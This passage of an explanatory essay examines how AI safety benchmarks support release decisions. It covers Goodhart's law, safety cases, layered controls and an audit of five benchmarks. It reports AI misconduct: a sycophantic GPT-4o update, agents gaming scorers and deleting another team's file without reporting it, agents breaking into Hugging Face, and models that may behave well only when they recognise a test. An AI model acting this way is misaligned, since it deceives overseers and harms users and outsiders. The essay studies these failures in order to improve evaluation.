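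Stein-Perlman makes similar complaints about the other companies. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them to human performance. Anthropic pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous, but a model can be weaker than a dangerous model and still be dangerous. For an earlier model, Anthropic had said that one biology benchmark had become too easy to rule anything out. It used the benchmark again for Claude 4 without repeating the warning. (Stein-Perlman does accept that DeepMind's scores on hacking tests were low enough to suggest that its models weren't dangerous.)

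In a comment on the article, one reader defended the high thresholds, arguing that the tests didn't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model could beat experts on them and still be of little use to an attacker. The laboratory trial with novices gives this argument some support, since models that did very well on virology questions gave the novices no clear benefit. But a company that discounts high scores on these grounds still needs some other reason to believe that its model is safe. The reader agreed that Anthropic should have been more open about its reasons.

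Stein-Perlman also doubted that test results had much influence on what companies did. OpenAI's announcements about Astra are evidence that they can affect a company's decisions, since OpenAI tightened its security after seeing the results. The evidence is limited because OpenAI was also responding to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It had paused some training for two weeks because of that incident, so the test results did not cause the whole delay.

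### A release that good scores didn't prevent

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update did well on the company's standard evaluations and that the small share of users who were given it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

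The scores may all have been correct. OpenAI's mistake was in the decision inference, where it gave good results on the behaviours it had measured more weight than a warning about one it hadn't. It has since said that it will block a release over such concerns even when the numbers look good. That rule will be hard to follow because testers often have vague worries about models that turn out to be fine, and each delay has drawbacks. It would be sensible to spend a few days checking whether a vague worry is justified, which takes little effort compared with withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people.

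### When the score becomes the target

OpenAI traced part of the problem to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them to one that is right. The ratings had been a reasonable sign of a good answer, but they became less reliable once the model was trained to increase them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

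The same thing can happen to a release test. Suppose developers learn which behaviours the test in the earlier example checks for and remove only those. The test now catches 45% of dangerous models instead of 90%, and still passes 95% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 55 dangerous and 855 safe ones pass, so about 6% of the models that pass are dangerous, up from 1.2%. Average scores would improve, and anyone who didn't know why would conclude that models had become safer.

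If training a model to refuse a test's requests also teaches it to refuse dangerous requests in general, its better score reflects a real improvement. Evaluators can check for this by testing the model on new prompts.

A developer that wants to release its model benefits from a high score on a refusal test, which it can get by making the model refuse too much. It also benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous ability, which it can get by not trying very hard to elicit the ability. This can happen without anyone cheating. An engineer who sees a suspiciously low score on a programming benchmark will look for a bug, but may have less reason to look for one when a low score on a dangerous-ability test means the product can be released on time.

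Developers can protect a test by replacing its contents. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data included some of ExploitBench, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. OpenAI reports that Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found and used two flaws nobody had known about. Requiring an over-refusal score alongside every refusal score also helps, because a developer can't improve both by making its model stricter.

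### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, and aviation, railways and other fields later followed. For AI, Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer first describe the whole system and where it will operate, then list the outcomes that must be prevented. The developer breaks the claim that these outcomes won't happen into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A benchmark score can support one of the smaller claims, but the developer still needs the argument that connects them.

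"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" describes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system can be trusted not to cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. The paper predicts that developers will rely on these arguments in roughly that order as models become more capable.

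For hacking, OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is unable to do harm, so its case rests largely on controls. Suppose that an identity check stops 90% of attackers, refusals stop 80% and monitoring stops 70%. If the three work independently, 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.6%, of attackers get past them all. But the attackers who can fool an identity check may also be the most skilled at getting round refusals and monitoring. In the worst case, everyone who passes the identity check also gets past the other two, so 10% of attackers get through. A developer that has tested each control separately can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, and would need to have people attack all the controls together to find out.

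A safety case also needs a limit on acceptable risk. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example and recommend lower limits for worse outcomes, as in aviation. By the earlier formula, 0.1% is the right cut-off if wrongly releasing a model is 999 times as bad as wrongly withholding it. After a model passes the example test, the odds that it is dangerous are about 1 to 86. To reach the 0.1% limit, or odds of 1 to 999, the developer would need other evidence that is about 12 times as likely to appear with a safe model as with a dangerous one.

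Developers who write their own safety cases may leave out dangers they haven't thought of. Clymer and colleagues therefore want outside experts to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is unsafe, and a regulator to weigh the two, as in a trial. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventor meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. That history is a reason for caution, but outside critics of an AI model might still find something useful.

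Their main objection is that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the method and left out much of its substance. Engineers justify calling an aircraft safe by pointing to decisions throughout its design that made a crash less likely, as well as to tests in which it didn't crash. The critics think safety cases for AI concentrate on tests of the finished model and include too little about earlier choices, such as which dangerous material to leave out of the training data. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", an exercise in approving a decision the company has already made.

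Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking a safety case after release and to withdraw approval if new evidence invalidates it. Feakins and colleagues want this work to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. Under either approach, if attackers discovered a jailbreak that got past most of Astra's controls, OpenAI would have to reconsider the release, even though the scores it relied on in September would not have changed.

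## Which of these inferences do current safety benchmarks support?

A developer writing a safety case mostly has to use existing benchmarks. These usually come with some evidence that their scores are correct, but little evidence that the scores predict anything outside the test.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recorded which risks each one covers, how it produces a score and what connects that score to the real world. The last column of this table, which isn't part of their review, matches each feature to the inference it affects most.

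| Feature | Benchmarks out of 210 | Inference affected |
|---|---|---|
| Takes its definitions from an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 (38%) | Scoring |
| Uses fixed test data | 186 (89%) | Generalization |
| Tests only risks that its makers defined in advance | 170 (81%) | Extrapolation |
| Tests isolated single messages instead of conversations | 143 (68%) | Extrapolation |
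| Says which risks it leaves out | 72 (34%) | Extrapolation |
| Relies mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions | 166 (79%) | Decision |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 (17%) | Decision |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 (7%) | Decision |

Of the 40 benchmarks that go beyond predefined risks, 33 search for new examples of a familiar kind of failure, for instance by having a program repeatedly rewrite a prompt. Five test for problems that other machine-learning researchers had already documented, such as poor performance on data unlike the training data. Only two look for failures that nobody had anticipated.

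Testing for known risks is worthwhile because developers need to know whether they have fixed them. But a good result is no evidence about other risks. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model had passed tests that didn't measure sycophancy.

Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as indications of a trend, not exact measurements. Some of the features also do not weaken certain claims. For example, a fixed set of single questions is a reasonable test of a product that answers single questions.

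Nearly all the benchmarks (94%) come with some acknowledgement of uncertainty, but it is usually a disclaimer. Yu and colleagues suggest treating a test's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do, to allow for what the test misses. This makes sense for dangers the test leaves out, but not for the rate of a particular failure, because testers choose difficult prompts. For example, GPT-5.4's rate of harassment was far lower in use than in OpenAI's test.

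Benchmarks of ability have similar weaknesses. Andrew Bean led a 2025 review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks. According to Khan and Hadfield-Menell's summary, the review found that nearly all the benchmarks had weaknesses in the definition of a concept, the test built from it or the support for their claims. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers of the other articles couldn't easily tell whether a difference between two models' scores reflected ability or chance.

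### An audit of five benchmarks

Averages over hundreds of benchmarks don't show which inferences a particular score supports, so the audit below covers HarmBench, AILuminate, the Virology Capabilities Test, BBQ and one test from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results from the AI security company Gray Swan.

The tracker launched on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. This audit covers one of them, Reward Hacking, which measures how often AI agents cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that each model attempts 25 scenarios in 11 environments and testers repeat each version five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%.

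In the table, "evidence" means the makers report a measurement that could have counted against the inference. "Argument only" means they give reasons but no such measurement, and "none" means they give neither. The marks are based on the makers' main account of each benchmark. For the tracker, that is its overview page and press reports of the results.

| Benchmark | What the makers say it does | Scoring | Generalization | Extrapolation | Decision |
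|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Compares automated attacks, and models' resistance to them | Evidence | Argument only | Argument only | None |
| AILuminate | Grades how often a chatbot breaks a written safety policy | Evidence | Evidence | None | Argument only |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Measures ability to solve practical problems in virology | Evidence | Argument only | Argument only | Argument only |
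| BBQ | Measures reliance on social stereotypes in answering questions | Evidence | Argument only | Argument only | None |
| Gray Swan's cheating test | Measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks | None | Evidence | Argument only | None |

The table leaves out the explanation inference, which matters only if a claim is about an underlying property. HarmBench's full score would be hard to interpret as a measure of one property, because it combines refusing harmful requests with not reproducing copyrighted text.

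### Are the scores correct?

HarmBench compared its judge's labels with people's, and MLCommons did the same for AILuminate. These comparisons are evidence that the judges' labels match people's, although the agreement wasn't perfect. HarmBench's judge did worse when Eiras and colleagues rewrote responses as stories, so the original check doesn't cover every style.

BBQ and the virology test use answer keys instead of a judge, so their accuracy depends on whether the keys are right. Crowdworkers answered a sample of BBQ's questions and mostly agreed with its key. The virology test is harder to check this way because experts without AI scored only about 22% on it, which could mean that the questions are very hard or that some of the key's answers are wrong. The main reason to believe that the questions are very hard is that other virologists reviewed them.

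Gray Swan's overview page defines the score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, but reports no check of how accurately cheating was identified. The "none" in the table applies only to the overview. The company describes its methods on separate pages, which may report a check.

A check would be valuable because the definition is broad. According to Faisal, it includes tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. An employer would want to know about this, but the cause could be carelessness rather than cheating, and two models with the same score might differ in which of these caused their failures.

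### Would the scores hold on a similar test?

The tracker is rated "evidence" for generalization because it reports confidence intervals. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The interval is narrow enough to distinguish it from Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, but Claude's true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% or Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private, which reduces the chance that models have trained on them.

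AILuminate's score is more debatable. Its developers consider judge error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, which suggests that the chance selection of prompts matters less. That is plausible with 12,000 secret prompts. But contractors wrote those prompts, so the score is evidence about how a model would respond to more prompts from the same contractors, and extending it to prompts from other people requires further argument.

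HarmBench arguably deserves a better mark too. It found that the maximum response length strongly affected how often attacks succeeded, so it fixed that length for everyone. This makes scores comparable among people who follow the same procedure. But the finding also shows that scores depend on the procedure, so their comparability isn't evidence that they would hold under a different one.

BBQ has tens of thousands of questions, but they come from a few hundred templates, with details such as names changed. Many questions are therefore near-copies, and their number exaggerates how much information the test contains. Gringras found that BBQ scores also depend on the answer format. The virology test draws on many specialists and laboratory methods, which is a reason to expect similar results on other questions of the same kind, but a test on new questions would be better evidence.

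### Do the scores predict anything outside the test?

None of the five benchmark papers gives evidence for extrapolation, and their arguments for it vary in strength. HarmBench adds context to some requests so that a search engine would be a poor substitute for the model's help. BBQ bases each template on a stereotype that researchers or journalists had documented. Both choices make the tests more relevant, but neither shows how a model's score relates to what happens to users.

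Other researchers have tried to find out whether the virology test's extrapolation holds. If the marks included their work, the test's extrapolation would be marked "evidence", though the laboratory trial with novices couldn't rule out either a moderate reduction in success or a doubling.

AILuminate says it does not assess actual harm, so its "none" is not a flaw in it as a measure of policy violations. The "none" matters because AILuminate also suggests using its grade in release decisions, which depend on harm.

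Gray Swan's tracker has a similar gap. It is meant to help companies assess the risks of deploying particular models, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), but that stated purpose doesn't include an argument about how much cheating would be too much. By contrast, the makers of the virology test argue that if a public model can outperform virologists on practical problems, governments should consider controlling access to that ability, as they do with other research that has both peaceful and dangerous uses.

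HarmBench and BBQ have "none" for a better reason: neither paper proposes its benchmark as a release test. The BBQ paper warns that a low bias score doesn't prove a model unbiased. Others have drawn larger conclusions anyway, as with the dashboard that uses HarmBench to grade companies on systemic risk.

### Why good evidence for every step may not be enough

Someone could try to fill the gaps in the table with a separate study for each inference. Reynolds argues that even if every study were sound, together they might not support the conclusion. The principle in symbols is:

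Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Even if the evidence for each of two inferences is strong enough for its purpose, the evidence for making the first inference and then the second may not be.

Reynolds gives an example with two hypothetical results. In one study, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when the test supplies the relevant texts. In another, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from an application that searches for its own sources. These results don't show that the lawyers' final memos will be reliable, because the first study didn't test searching and the second counted only citations that were in the drafts. If the application overlooks an important case in 20% of its searches, a fifth of the final memos could be seriously wrong even though both results are true.

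To prevent this, an evaluator should check that one study ends where the next begins. Five things have to match:

- the system, such as a model alone or a model with a search tool and a lawyer
- the population of cases, defined by a rule for which ones to include
- the conditions, such as the prompts, tools and instructions to reviewers
- the outcome, such as a wrong answer, a faulty draft or a loss to a client
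- the period, including the version of the software

If one of these differs, the evaluator needs further evidence to connect the two studies. Using the same term for both, such as "legal reasoning" or "the model", doesn't provide that evidence.

Some vendors of legal research tools made this mistake when they advertised their products as free of hallucinations, or made-up information, because the tools searched trusted databases. They inferred what the whole product would output from a property of one component, without evidence for the connection. Reynolds cites a later evaluation that found hallucinations in responses to more than 17% of queries to two of the leading tools.

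### When the studies match but the prediction is still wrong

Two studies can match on all five points and still give a wrong answer when combined. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft is defective, and Z whether the memo is still defective after a lawyer has reviewed it. The probability of a defective memo, given the benchmark score, is:

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B)

The sum covers both possibilities for D, a defective draft and a sound one. One study might measure P(D | B), how often systems with a given score produce defective drafts. Another might measure P(Z | D), how often defects survive review, averaged over all systems. But the formula requires P(Z | D, B), the rate for systems with that score. An evaluator can substitute the average only if review works equally well for high-scoring and low-scoring systems.

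Suppose system A scores well on the benchmark and 10 of its 100 draft memos are defective, while system B scores badly and 40 of its 100 are defective. Lawyers catch 45 of the 50 defective drafts, or 90%. If they catch 90% of each system's defective drafts, one will remain from A and four from B. But A's mistakes may be mostly omissions, which are hard to notice, and B's may be mostly invented citations, which any lawyer can check. If the lawyers catch five of A's defective drafts and all 40 of B's, the overall rate is still 90%, but five defective memos remain from A and none from B, even though A scored better on the benchmark.

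Comparing the two studies' descriptions would not reveal this. The evaluator has to know enough about the subject to suspect that review might work differently for different systems. Reynolds adds that shared data can make a combined argument look stronger than it is. For example, 20 responses from one model are not evidence about 20 models.

### A law firm tests its own assistant

Reynolds works through a longer case with invented results. An employment-law firm in Ontario is considering an assistant that searches the firm's legal database and drafts one-page memos, which a lawyer then checks line by line. The underlying model scores high on a legal benchmark. The firm wants to use the assistant for two kinds of request: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employee should receive.

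The firm tests the assistant on 200 past requests of each kind instead of relying on the benchmark. Before seeing any drafts, two lawyers independently list the authorities each memo must cite. The assistant then writes one draft under normal conditions and another after the researchers insert irrelevant cases near the top of its search results. A memo is defective if a citation doesn't lead to a real source, a cited source doesn't support the point it's cited for, or the memo omits a required authority.

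The firm decides in advance to accept a defect rate below 3% after review. The evidence supports a use only if the 95% upper bound on its defect rate is below 3% and every citation in the final memos resolves. The evidence counts against the use if the lower bound is above 3% or any citation in the final memos fails to resolve.

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective memos after review | 95% bound on final defect rate | Result |
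|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | Defeated |

Under normal conditions, review cut the number of defective documents by 97% for termination clauses but by only 65% for notice. A firm that assumed a single success rate for its lawyers would have been wrong about at least one kind of request. Averaging the two kinds would also have been misleading, because the average final defect rate of 4.75% is too high even though the assistant met the firm's standard for termination clauses.

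These results don't show whether the benchmark predicts defects in legal memos. The firm tested only one assistant, so the benchmark score was the same for every request and can't explain why some went better than others. To find out, researchers would need to give the same requests to several systems with different scores.

The firm doesn't need to know, however, because direct evidence about its own work takes the place of the benchmark in the argument. Reynolds calls this "replacement". In "composition", one study supplies the starting point for the next, and in "convergence", separate studies independently support the same claim. Only composition shows that the benchmark score predicts the local result, though people often call all three "a benchmark plus local validation".

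Even for the supported use, the result applies only to this version of the assistant, this database and this kind of review. The firm would have to test again after a major update, and would still have to decide whether the time saved justifies the remaining errors.

### Doesn't Kane already say this?

Kane's method already requires evaluators to state every assumption in an argument, which would include the assumption that two studies concern the same system or outcome. A reader could therefore fairly ask what the new principle adds.

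Reynolds accepts that Kane's framework has room for the principle, but replies that Kane's advice about the weakest link in a chain of reasoning assumes there is a chain. With AI, a developer may test the model, another company may build the product, and a third may study its users. Someone then assembles their results into an argument that none of them designed. That person needs to establish whether the results connect at all before looking for the weakest link.

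This is a good reason to use the checklist, though it makes the contribution more practical than theoretical. The makers of a language exam can plan all their validation studies together, whereas a hospital buying a chatbot has to use whatever studies it can find. How much the checklist helps is less clear, because, as Reynolds acknowledges, nobody has yet compared evaluators who use it with those who don't. Filling in five matching descriptions also can't make up for a poor study, and the hardest part, thinking of differences that might matter, still depends on expertise.

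### Details that an average removes

Sometimes one study could build on another, but the first study's report leaves out information the second needs. Suppose the hypothetical developer changes the software around its chatbot and reruns its 400 prompts, and the chatbot gives 20 unsafe responses both times. If the developer reports only the totals, readers can't tell whether the same 20 prompts produced the unsafe responses each time.

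Reynolds uses two measures to tell these cases apart. If δ is the change in the score on one item and N is the number of items, they are:

net change = (1/N) Σ δ

instability = (1/N) Σ |δ|

The net change is zero whether the same 20 prompts fail or 20 different ones do, because each new failure offsets one that has disappeared. Instability is the share of results that changed in either direction. It is zero if the same 20 prompts fail and 0.10 if all 20 are different, since 40 of the 400 results have changed. Reynolds cites a set of 32 comparisons in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The median net change was under one percentage point, but the median instability was nearly seven.

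A company that uses the chatbot for one subject needs to know whether failures have moved into that subject, and the overall 5% doesn't show this. Low instability isn't enough to show that the chatbot is safe, because it could give the same dangerous answer every time. The developer could solve both problems by publishing results for each prompt, or by letting an auditor see them if the prompts have to stay secret.

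### From cheating in a test to serious misconduct

We can apply the check to the tracker's argument for extrapolation. Cawley (2026) states the claim in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Faisal supports it with research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Together, the two results suggest that models with low cheating scores are less likely to do something seriously wrong.

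| What must match | Where the cheating test ends | Where Anthropic's result begins |
|---|---|---|
| System | Models on the market, such as GPT-6.2 Astra | Models that had learned to cheat |
| Population | 25 scenarios written by Gray Swan | Training tasks |
| Conditions | A finished model at work | A model still in training |
| Outcome | The share of runs in which the model cheats | Whether the model learned to cheat |
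| Period | Tests that include models from November 2026 | Research published in August 2026 |

The two results differ on all five points. The difference in outcome is probably the most important. If a finished model cheats in 4% of test runs, it could have learned to cheat in training or misunderstood some of the instructions. Anthropic's result is relevant only to the first explanation. A model could also learn to cheat in training and then avoid cheating in tests that it recognises.

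The claim could still be true. Anthropic's research gives a reason to take cheating seriously, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July showed that cheating can hurt outsiders. According to Faisal, the OpenAI agents involved had been looking for ways to deceive an automatic scorer. But one case isn't enough to estimate how much less likely a model that cheats in 0.8% of test runs is to carry out such an attack than one that cheats in 8%.

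A study connecting cheating scores to serious misconduct would measure both in the same models. The tracker has cheating scores for 20 models, so researchers could test those models for serious misconduct in quite different situations and see whether the models that cheated most also behaved worst. With only 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, and the interval would be wider after allowing for similarities among models from the same company. Researchers would also have to check that the relationship didn't just reflect which models are best at recognising tests.

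A company choosing an agent may be able to avoid the question, as the law firm did. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment as well as the average, so the company can look first at the environments most like its own work. It can then run two or three of the best candidates on copies of its real tasks and have employees check the logs for cheating, deleted files and false reports. A month of these logs would be better evidence about that company's risk than a small difference between two models on the tracker, although a rare disaster might not occur in that time.
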